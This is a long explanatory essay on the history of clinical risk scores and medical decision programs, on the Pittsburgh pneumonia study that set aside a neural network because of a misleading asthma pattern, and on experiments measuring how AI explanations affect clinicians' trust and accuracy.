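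Patients did no worse with the simpler score. Among 50,984 patients, 8.6% died within 30 days at the CURB-65 hospitals and 9.7% at the PSI hospitals, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, illnesses and neighbourhood. Kaal and colleagues suggest that this is because CURB-65 classifies more patients as severe, who then get stronger antibiotics. The PSI hospitals may also have had sicker patients. Their patients were poorer, and the insurance data did not include smoking habits or how ill each patient was on arrival. The result is weak evidence that CURB-65 saves lives, but it makes it hard to argue that an AUC lower by 0.03 led to many extra deaths.

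Hatton and colleagues report that the vast majority of doctors cannot recall CURB-65, even though it has only five items, and that British hospitals record it for only about a quarter of patients at the first assessment. When an American hospital group built an automatic version into its software, which made the score easier to get but no easier to understand, emergency departments treated more pneumonia patients at home.

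### When doctors know the score and overrule it

Convenience doesn't explain everything, though. Aujesky and colleagues studied 12 American emergency departments that had taken part in a trial of the PSI. The staff had a form with instructions for calculating the score, a printed recommendation, training, reminders and feedback on their decisions. They still admitted 258 of 689 low-risk patients (37%). They followed the guidance more closely for higher-risk patients, sending home only 20 of 617 (3%).

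Within a week, research nurses asked the doctors why they had admitted low-risk patients. For 72% of these patients, doctors cited another illness, most often of the lungs, heart or nervous system. For 29% they cited a worrying symptom or test result, and for 19% a request from the patient's own doctor or a consultant. For 12%, they thought the pneumonia was worse than the score indicated. None of the eight categories of answer was failure to understand the index, but doctors chose mostly from a prepared list and may have given neater reasons than the ones they acted on.

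Many of these doctors overruled the index because they could see what it left out. The PSI does not include chronic lung disease, for instance, so a doctor who reads its list of items can notice the omission and decide that a patient with bad asthma belongs in hospital. In Meehl's famous example of the same thing, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we ignore it because we know he has just broken his leg. People are too quick to see such exceptions, however. Aujesky and colleagues thought that the doctors were often right to overrule the score, but did not compare what happened to the patients.

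### A published score and a partly secret one

APACHE II and APACHE III, two scores for patients in intensive care, differ in secrecy. William Knaus and colleagues published APACHE II in full in 1985. It gives points for 12 measurements, such as temperature, blood pressure and sodium, and adds points for age and chronic illness, up to a maximum of 71. The risk of dying in hospital then follows from one line:

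log odds of death = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 if the patient had emergency surgery + a weight for the diagnosis

A patient with a score of 20, no surgery and a diagnosis whose weight is zero has log odds of −0.597, which is a risk of 35%. Anyone with the paper and a pocket calculator can check this.

APACHE III followed in 1991, with more measurements, more diagnoses and data from 17,440 patients in 40 American hospitals. Knaus and colleagues published the points but not the equations that turned them into a risk of death, which a company sold to hospitals as part of a software system. The new version was somewhat more accurate. When Beck and colleagues tested both on patients in southern England in 2003, APACHE III had an AUC of about 0.87 and APACHE II about 0.84, and neither was well calibrated.

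Intensive care units around the world mostly stayed with APACHE II, and researchers still use it to describe how ill their patients were. This is probably the clearest case in which doctors passed over a more accurate model that they could not fully inspect. But APACHE III also cost money and needed more data, so it is hard to tell how much legibility mattered. SAPS II, a French-led score published in 1993 with its equation printed in the paper, was free and nearly as accurate as APACHE III. Price alone would have been reason enough for a hospital in Leeds or Lyon to reject APACHE III. When APACHE IV appeared in 2006, its developers made the equations available.

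### The Leeds abdominal pain system

Some of the programs that doctors did not take up had impressive results. In Leeds, the surgeon Timothy de Dombal and colleagues built a system to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It worked by Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, and treated every symptom as independent of the others:

P(disease, given the symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(first symptom, given the disease) × P(second symptom, given the disease) × …

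Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have pain that will go away by itself. Pain has moved to the lower right in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, and the abdomen is rigid in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. For a patient with both signs, multiplying each group's share of patients by the rates of the two signs gives 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014 for pain that will go away. The chance of appendicitis is therefore 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.014), or 90%. The real system chose among seven diagnoses and used many more symptoms, but it relied on a table of percentages from earlier patients, which a surgeon could read.

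De Dombal and colleagues reported the test in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972). They followed 304 patients as they arrived. For each patient, they compared the final diagnosis with the computer's and with that of the most senior doctor who saw the patient. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases and the doctor in 79.6%.

A larger study followed in 1986, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. Adams and colleagues compared periods before and after the system became available to doctors. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 46% to 65%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share with a burst appendix fell from 24% to 12%. Doctors used the system in three-quarters of the cases where they could have, and mostly liked it.

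The system nevertheless failed to become routine, partly for two reasons unrelated to legibility. First, doctors who used the computer had to fill in a structured form about the patient's symptoms, and they got feedback on their diagnoses. The doctors' own diagnoses had become more accurate during the early trials in Leeds, and Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter concluded in 1992 that much of the improvement came from the forms, which a hospital could use without the computer. Second, the percentages did not transfer well between places, because patients and the way doctors record symptoms differ, and the system did worse in Copenhagen than in Leeds.

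### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, comes closest to a test of whether doctors would accept a program that was legible but inconvenient. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules that specialists had helped to write. One rule was that if an organism was rod-shaped, stained a certain way and grew without oxygen, there was fairly good evidence that it was *Bacteroides*. The program prompted the doctor for facts about the patient and chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. The doctor could type "why" to see which rule had prompted a question, or "how" to see which rules had led to a conclusion.

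*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979, compared treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis. For each patient, plans came from MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts judged the plans without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% of each specialist's. The test was small, and the experts evidently disagreed a good deal among themselves, but MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists whose knowledge it was meant to copy.

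No hospital ever used MYCIN to treat patients. It ran on a large shared research computer, had no connection to patients' records, and required a doctor to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal. The doctor could telephone a specialist in less time. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, and its developers worried about who would be liable for bad advice.

Yet MYCIN could explain its advice, the ability physicians rated most important in a survey by Randy Teach and Shortliffe. For the survey, published in 1981 as *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, American physicians, many of whom had come to a course on medical computing, rated a list of possible requirements for such programs. They put never making a mistake in diagnosis or treatment near the bottom, perhaps because they did not expect it of colleagues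 either.

This survey measured what physicians asked for before they had such a program, in a group unusually interested in computers, so it does not prove that doctors insist on legibility, though people often cite it as proof. The physicians also gave a high rating to having a program available wherever and whenever they needed it, which MYCIN was not. They probably wanted explanations in addition to convenience and would not have accepted them in its place. Later experiments have tested how explanations affect doctors who receive them.

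INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. The physician Jack Myers and colleagues described more than 500 diseases, each with a list of findings. For every finding, they recorded how strongly it suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the doctors who had treated the patients got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal got 35.

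INTERNIST-1's makers decided that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among the faults they listed were that it could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, and that it could not explain its reasoning. Poor legibility was therefore one recorded reason for not using the program, but several other faults would have kept it out of hospitals anyway, and a session could take over an hour. Parts of INTERNIST-1 survived in a successor, QMR, which doctors used more as an electronic reference book, looking up which diseases fitted a finding and making the diagnosis themselves.

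### Two tools for chest pain

Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are not having a heart attack, and in the 1980s American hospitals put many of them in expensive coronary care beds to be safe. Lee Goldman and colleagues used a computer to derive a decision tree from patients' symptoms, histories and electrocardiograms. The tree fit on one page, and a doctor could follow it without a computer.

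In 1988, they reported a test on 4,770 patients at six hospitals. The tree caught 88% of heart attacks, the same as the doctors' decisions about coronary care. It correctly ruled out a heart attack in 74% of the patients without one, compared with 71% for the doctors. Following it would have cut unnecessary coronary care admissions by 11.5%.

When Goldman's group gave doctors at a Boston hospital the tree's risk estimates, the doctors looked at them for fewer than half the patients and almost never changed a decision because of them. Their main reasons were that they trusted their own judgement and were short of time. *Failure of Information as an Intervention to Modify Clinical Management*, a 1995 controlled trial by Lee and colleagues, found no effect on admissions or costs. Being readable, quick and slightly better than the doctors was not enough to get the tree adopted. But the failure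 was not inevitable, since seven years after the trial a determined effort by staff at a Chicago hospital got a newer Goldman rule into use there.

ACI-TIPI spared doctors nearly all the work of calculating a patient's risk. It was a logistic regression with seven inputs, including age, sex, whether chest pain was the main complaint, and several features of the heart tracing. An earlier version required a calculator, and doctors seldom used that version once the researchers stopped asking them to. For ACI-TIPI, the team put the formula inside the electrocardiograph, which printed the probability of a heart attack or threatened heart attack at the top of the tracing.

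Harry Selker and colleagues tested it on 10,689 patients at ten hospitals, switching the printed probability on and off in alternate months, and published the results in 1998. Among patients who turned out to have no such heart problem, the effect was modest and depended on how many coronary care beds the hospital had. Where these beds were plentiful, admissions to them fell from 15% to 12%. Patients who did need admission were just as likely to get it when the probability was printed. The team estimated that wide use could spare the United States some 200,000 unnecessary admissions a year.

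Manufacturers offered ACI-TIPI on their machines, but it never became a normal part of emergency care. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that doctors disliked its predecessor because they did not understand the regression behind it, which would suggest that legibility mattered. But doctors had shown just as little interest in Goldman's tree, which contains no regression. Better blood tests for heart damage then made both tools less useful. The HEART score, the chest pain score that did catch on, dates from 2008. Its Dutch inventors modelled it on the Apgar score and used their judgement to assign 0, 1 or 2 points to each of five items.

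### Published equations that need a computer

If doctors preferred short scores because they could work them out by hand, that preference should have faded once every consulting room had a computer. In the prevention of heart disease, it largely has. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle published QRISK3 in 2017, using the records of 7.9 million people in England to build it and another 2.7 million to test it. NICE recommends the score, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from around twenty facts, including ethnicity, postcode, migraine and severe mental illness. The equations raise age and body mass index to unusual powers and let the effect of many conditions vary with age. Doctors could not do this calculation by hand, but the software that holds the patient's record fills in most of the facts and shows the result.

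Khan and colleagues published the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations in late 2023, using data from more than six million people. The equations add kidney function to the usual blood pressure and cholesterol measurements and leave out race. Their coefficients are public, but calculating risk without software would be tedious. American blood pressure guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2025.

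Both sets of equations are accurate by the standards of this field. In their developers' own tests, QRISK3 had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men, and PREVENT had about 0.79 and 0.76. These figures can't be compared directly, because QRISK3's test included people from 25 to 84, and people are easier to rank by risk when their ages differ widely.

So medicine quite readily gave up calculating scores by hand at the bedside, at least where the software needed no extra typing, but it kept the practice of publishing the equations. A general practitioner who sees a QRISK3 result of 14% cannot trace it through the equations, and at that moment is hardly better off than with FRAX, whose weights are secret. But a statistician, a rival research group or a guideline committee can trace it, and the doctor can recognise and correct the inputs. QRISK3 is still less legible than the Apgar score,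 because the person using it relies on somebody else having read the model.

It is less clear that medicine insisted on publishing its models as a matter of principle. Universities and charities built both models, largely with public data, and had good reason to publish them. Both are regressions, which guideline committees know how to assess. A neural network would probably have been little more accurate with only twenty facts to work from. Neither case shows whether doctors would have rejected a much better model because it was secret or unreadable.

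Publishing an equation doesn't guarantee that software using it will show the right risk. In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator warned that the QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne, a records system used by thousands of practices, had been giving the wrong risk for some patients. The equation was correct, but the software was entering incorrect patient data into it. Doctors had to recall patients whose risk might have been miscalculated. Because the equation was public, anyone with the correct data could work out the right answer.

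## The pneumonia study that set a neural network aside

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh decided not to try out a neural network on pneumonia patients because they could not see what it had learned. Advocates of legible models often cite this decision. It is more direct evidence of motive than the history of APACHE III or MYCIN, because one of the researchers later wrote that legibility was the reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) tells the story, and we can check parts of it against the project's earlier papers.

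### The asthma rule

The project aimed to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The team tried many methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and a rule learner. A rule learner searches data for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a certain level, predict low risk". The main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died.

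Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner produced a strange rule one night: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma probably noticed trouble breathing sooner and reached hospital earlier. Doctors then admitted them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

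The neural network was the most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team assumed that it had also learned the asthma pattern. A hospital that followed its predictions might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

Caruana and colleagues write that the team could have repaired this error by retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabelling all the asthma patients as deaths. But the team had no good way to look for similar errors. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known. So the team decided to continue only with models they could read, such as logistic regression.

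This first-hand account appeared about twenty years after the event, and the project's papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not mention the asthma rule. They do show that the worry existed at the time. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues call the network's black-box nature a weakness because people can't easily inspect what it has learned or correct it with medical knowledge.

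The team also had practical reasons to want a simpler model. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, described the ideal model as one that needed only a few facts and that a doctor could work out on paper. A later network from the project needed 196 inputs. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, thought that electronic records might supply such data in another 10 to 15 years. This group, which included Caruana, was also quite keen on the network and wrote that experimental studies of such models might be well worthwhile. Legibility was probably one reason for holding the network back in the 1990s, but a hospital of that time would have struggled to use it anyway.

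Some retellings go beyond what the study reported. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) says the researchers "deploy" a logistic regression in place of the neural network. Caruana and colleagues do write that logistic regression "was used instead", but they don't describe any hospital using it.

The model from these records that did reach hospitals was the PSI, a 20-variable pneumonia score. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997), which introduced it, gives the same figure of 14,199 adult inpatients. The 2005 paper confirms that the PSI was developed with data from 78 American hospitals. Michael Fine, who led the work on the PSI, was also on the neural network team. The PSI has no item for asthma, so having asthma does not lower a patient's score, even though patients with asthma did well in hospital.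 Its developers also tested it on 38,039 other inpatients and on a group of 2,287 people that included outpatients.

### Risk under treatment

The asthma rule was a correct description of the records. It would have done harm only when somebody used it to decide who needed treatment. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Patients | Care in the records | Deaths in the records | Deaths if treated at home |
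|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% | 12% |

A logistic regression fitted to these records would give asthma a weight of −0.75. If a hospital then sent home everyone whose predicted risk was below 6%, it would send home the patients with asthma, and 200 of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 50. For a decision about home treatment, the weight should have been +0.61.

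Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The team held back 4,352 of their patients to test the models, but the asthma patients in that group had received the same special care as those in the training data. A model that predicted a 5% risk for them would have looked accurate.

This is confounding by treatment. A fact about the patient affects which treatment doctors give, the treatment affects the outcome, and the model attributes the treatment's effect to that fact. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe the result as a risk "under current care", which can mislead anyone considering changing that care.

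Better care may not fully explain why fewer asthma patients died. The records covered only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors admitted nearly everyone with asthma but only the sicker patients without it, the asthma patients in the records would have been less ill, and fewer would have died even without better care. Caruana reports the explanation the doctors thought likely but does not describe a test of it.

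The team knew they were taking this kind of risk. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced the ideal data, but it would have been unethical because some very ill people would have been sent home. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) describe the mistake as predicting who would survive with the usual hospital care when the team wanted to know who would survive without it.

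Published, legible equations can have the same problem. Van Geloven and colleagues entered an imaginary woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets into the PREDICT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke in New Zealand. Her five-year risk was 11%. When they changed only the entry for tablets to "no", it fell to 8%. She should not stop taking them. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Van Geloven and colleagues raise a similar concern about QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Some people in its data started statins during follow-up, so a patient may look low-risk partly because similar people later got the drug.

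### How much accuracy the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. This would be a large sacrifice by the standards of most comparisons on tabular data. But the figures come from the 2005 paper, which used different patients and predicted a different outcome. Cooper and colleagues trained 11 models on up to 1,601 people and tested them on another 686. They were predicting "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. The table gives the AUCs for six of the models:

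| Model | Trained on 800 patients | Trained on 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, with continuous measurements | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, with categories only | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The logistic regression did much worse when trained on twice as much data, so something probably went wrong with that regression. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their method of selecting variables may be to blame. The final version had 102 variables and, if dire outcomes were as common among the training patients as among the test patients, fewer than two dire outcomes per variable. The team had also changed how they coded some of the answers for that run. The network's lead shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.03 when it is compared with the regression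 trained on 800 patients.

The 35 rules, which used 22 variables, did better still, coming within 0.012 of a model that averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Simple Bayes, the method behind the Leeds abdominal pain system, did about as well as the rules, although its table of percentages for about 160 variables is a lot to read. Neither the rules nor the two versions of simple Bayes were significantly worse than the best network, but only 79 people in the test group had a dire outcome, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

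Using data on the 14,199 inpatients, the 1997 paper compared how well eight methods identified low-risk patients who might be treated at home. The team took the 10% of the test group that each model rated safest, then the safest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted how many of those patients had died. At every level, the death rates for all eight methods were within one percentage point of one another. Among the 30% rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died, whichever model was used.

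A difference of one percentage point can matter when error rates are only 1% to 3%. When the team repeated the test with different random splits of the patients, 0.9% of the 30% of patients the network rated safest had died, compared with 1.5% for a method that looked up similar past patients. Logistic regression was not significantly different from any of the other methods, but it had a slight unfair advantage because the researchers who built it had also used the test patients when choosing its variables. Caruana and colleagues put the network about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression in AUC on these patients. So the team gave up roughly 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC by choosing a legible model, much less than the famous figures suggest.

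Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains were worth having. Doctors had admitted 59.2% of the 686 test patients, and would have admitted 42.6% if they had followed the network. Of the 394 patients they would then have treated at home, five (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with five of the 280 (1.8%) they had actually sent home. American emergency departments saw about 1,256,000 people with pneumonia a year, and treating one in hospital cost $7,096 more than at home. On those figures, using the network would save about $1.5 billion a year, and each percentage-point cut in the admission rate would save $89 million.

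This is a good argument for using an accurate model, but it does not show that the model had to be opaque. The calculation compares the network with doctors' decisions and leaves out what the 35 rules would have saved. It also assumes that patients would have done just as well at home, though 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. In support, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 patients, but that trial used the PSI, which is a legible model.

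### A model that doctors could read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. In a logistic regression, every extra year of age must change the log odds of death by the same amount. An additive model replaces the single weight with a curve, which can be flat in one place and steep in another. Their version also allows for some interactions between pairs of facts:

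log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one fact, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, plotted as a heat map. The method fits the curves first and then searches for pairs that explain what the curves have missed. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. With the 46 single facts, that made 56 terms, each of which a doctor can view as a small graph.

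A patient's risk is simple to add up. The baseline log odds are about −2.2, a risk of 10%. The age curve is flat up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old who is average in every other way has log odds of −1.85, a risk of 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1, which raises the risk to about 30%.

The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Most of its lead over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other measurements into bands for the regression, and when the team gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01. If the old network really was 0.02 ahead of logistic regression, the additive model roughly matched it. A legible model may therefore have lost no accuracy on these patients,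 but the method did not exist in this form when the Pittsburgh team made their decision.

The same method nearly matched boosted trees at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, scoring 0.783 against their 0.784. But that model had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers looked at the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to go through them all.

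In the pneumonia model, asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues could repair this by deleting the term or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, uses this case and sets the effect of asthma to zero, but acknowledges that the true effect may well be above zero. In the invented example, setting the effect to zero would give the asthma patients a predicted risk of 10%, enough to keep them in hospital but still half their real risk at home. Caruana advises against leaving asthma out of the data, presumably because related facts, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect.

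The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the team had not recognised in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to protect patients, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suspects that these patients, too, got care sooner and more aggressively. Nobody had noticed because the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. These patterns are the best evidence that the team was right to hold the network back, because if they had corrected only the asthma error and gone ahead, the network would probably have kept the others.

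### What reading a model can miss

Two legible models, the rule learner and the logistic regression, learned the asthma error, but the team could correct it in the regression by changing one weight. The network might have been easier to check than the story implies. The team could have taken real patients, switched each of the 46 facts on or off in turn and watched the predictions change, much as FRAX's critics did with imaginary patients. This would probably have exposed the errors for both asthma and chest pain, although it could have missed errors that depended on several facts together.

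A reader also has to recognise an error when they see it. The asthma rule stood out because it lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, and every doctor knew that asthma was dangerous. Suppose instead that heart failure really adds 1.2 to the log odds of dying at home, but good hospital care has reduced the effect in the records to 0.5. The graph would slope the right way, so nobody would question it, but the model would badly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home. A formula for allocating donor livers later produced a similar anomaly for patients with cancer.

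The age curve's jumps at 67 and 86 are easy to see but hard to judge. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and that doctors may treat people over 85 differently, but they could not tell whether either jump was real. *Interpretability, Then What?* smooths the rise between 81 and 87 to make the model safer. That might be right for an admission decision if the rise came from poorer treatment of very old patients, but it would hide a true risk if those patients were frailer.

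Lasko and colleagues credit the legible model with exposing the asthma problem. But they think the 2015 team should have said that the model was built to answer the wrong question, and that changing the weights of odd-looking terms was only a patch. Caruana's later account comes close to agreeing. He points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' care would want the original asthma term, because it correctly predicts who will survive under normal care, even though the term is wrong for deciding whom to admit.

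Causal methods try to answer the right question from the start. Van Geloven and colleagues want models that predict a patient's risk under each available treatment, such as care at home or in hospital. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) uses the asthma case to argue for this approach and develops a model of how a patient's condition would change under a chosen series of treatments. Someone still has to decide which question to ask. Lasko and colleagues think the right question was what would happen if the hospital sent the patient home, while *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) says doctors wanted to know the risk if every patient got care of the same quality.

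*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) explains that these methods also rest on stronger assumptions than ordinary prediction does. Usually the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and they must contain similar patients who received each treatment. All 14,199 people in the Pittsburgh records were inpatients, so no causal method could have shown from those records alone how people with asthma would fare at home. By reading the rules, the team at least learned that there was a problem.

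## What explanations do to the trust of clinicians and patients

The Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule because they read their models before anyone used them on patients. A doctor on a ward rarely has that chance. If the hospital's model is opaque, the doctor usually gets a prediction and at most an after-the-fact explanation, such as a heat map on an X-ray or a list of the patient facts that most affected the prediction. Doctors say they want these explanations. In experiments, explanations often make doctors more willing to follow a model's advice but seldom make them much better at spotting bad advice.

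Nearly all these experiments added explanations to opaque models, so they provide only indirect evidence about how doctors would use a model they could read in full.

### What doctors say and what they do

In 2020, Diprose and colleagues published a survey of 170 physicians about an imaginary machine-learning calculator for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes a calculator that gave a risk estimate, presented in different ways, and recommended discharging or referring the patient. Most physicians (88%) preferred a version with an explanation, and those who felt they understood the output tended to trust it more. But the method of explanation did not change what they said they would do with the patient.

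Like the MYCIN-era survey of 1981, other surveys find that clinicians want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute care clinicians agreed that understanding how an AI system produces its output increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that such systems are reliable and accurate. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The study also showed physicians some false diagnoses with explanations, and half of the physicians trusted those diagnoses. The explanations may not have caused this misplaced trust, but they evidently did not prevent it.

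Doctors may not know how much an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. It also describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on the AI, largely without their noticing.

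Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared doctors' opinions of explanations with their prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a list of the facts that had influenced it most.

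The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The explanation made no difference to the shift in the vasopressor dose. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, but these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the listed facts made no physiological sense.

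There is no agreed right dose for a patient with sepsis, so this experiment can't show whether the advice improved care. It also used a very basic kind of explanation. But it is good evidence against relying on doctors' own reports of whether an explanation affected them.

### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is bad. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short case histories, with chest X-rays, of patients whose breathing was failing. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

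Each clinician was to judge two cases alone, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without any help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed:

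| Help from a model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Heat maps seemed to recover about two of the 11 points lost, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat but very probably did not recover the full loss.

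This was despite some fairly obvious clues. An X-ray in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the collarbones and vertebrae highlighted, because the model was using bone density as a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, yet some clinicians diagnosed it. The rule that asthma lowers the risk was easier to catch because it gave the direction of the effect. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used but not how it used them. The clinician would have had to notice the highlighted bones, guess that the model was estimating age, and decide that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

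Explanations can raise average accuracy without helping people spot mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Suppose an adviser like this is right in 80 cases out of 100. At those rates, people would get about 64 cases right without explanations and 67 with them, because explanations would make them agree more often with an adviser that is usually right. If the adviser were right in only 33 cases out of 100, the gain would disappear. Explanations can therefore look good in a trial because the model makes few errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit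 from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so agreeing with it more often could only help.

Source citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians answered each question alone, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

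What they did depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported the system's answer:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the system | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the system's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

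Relying on the sources was sensible on average. The system was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But this reliance left physicians very vulnerable to error when a source appeared to support a wrong answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small, though, and the physicians judged the sources for themselves, so the cases in the two columns may have differed in other ways.

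Studies have found mixed effects of explanations on clinicians' decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations worked as intended, and clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation for a wrong answer. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had made up the AI's advice.

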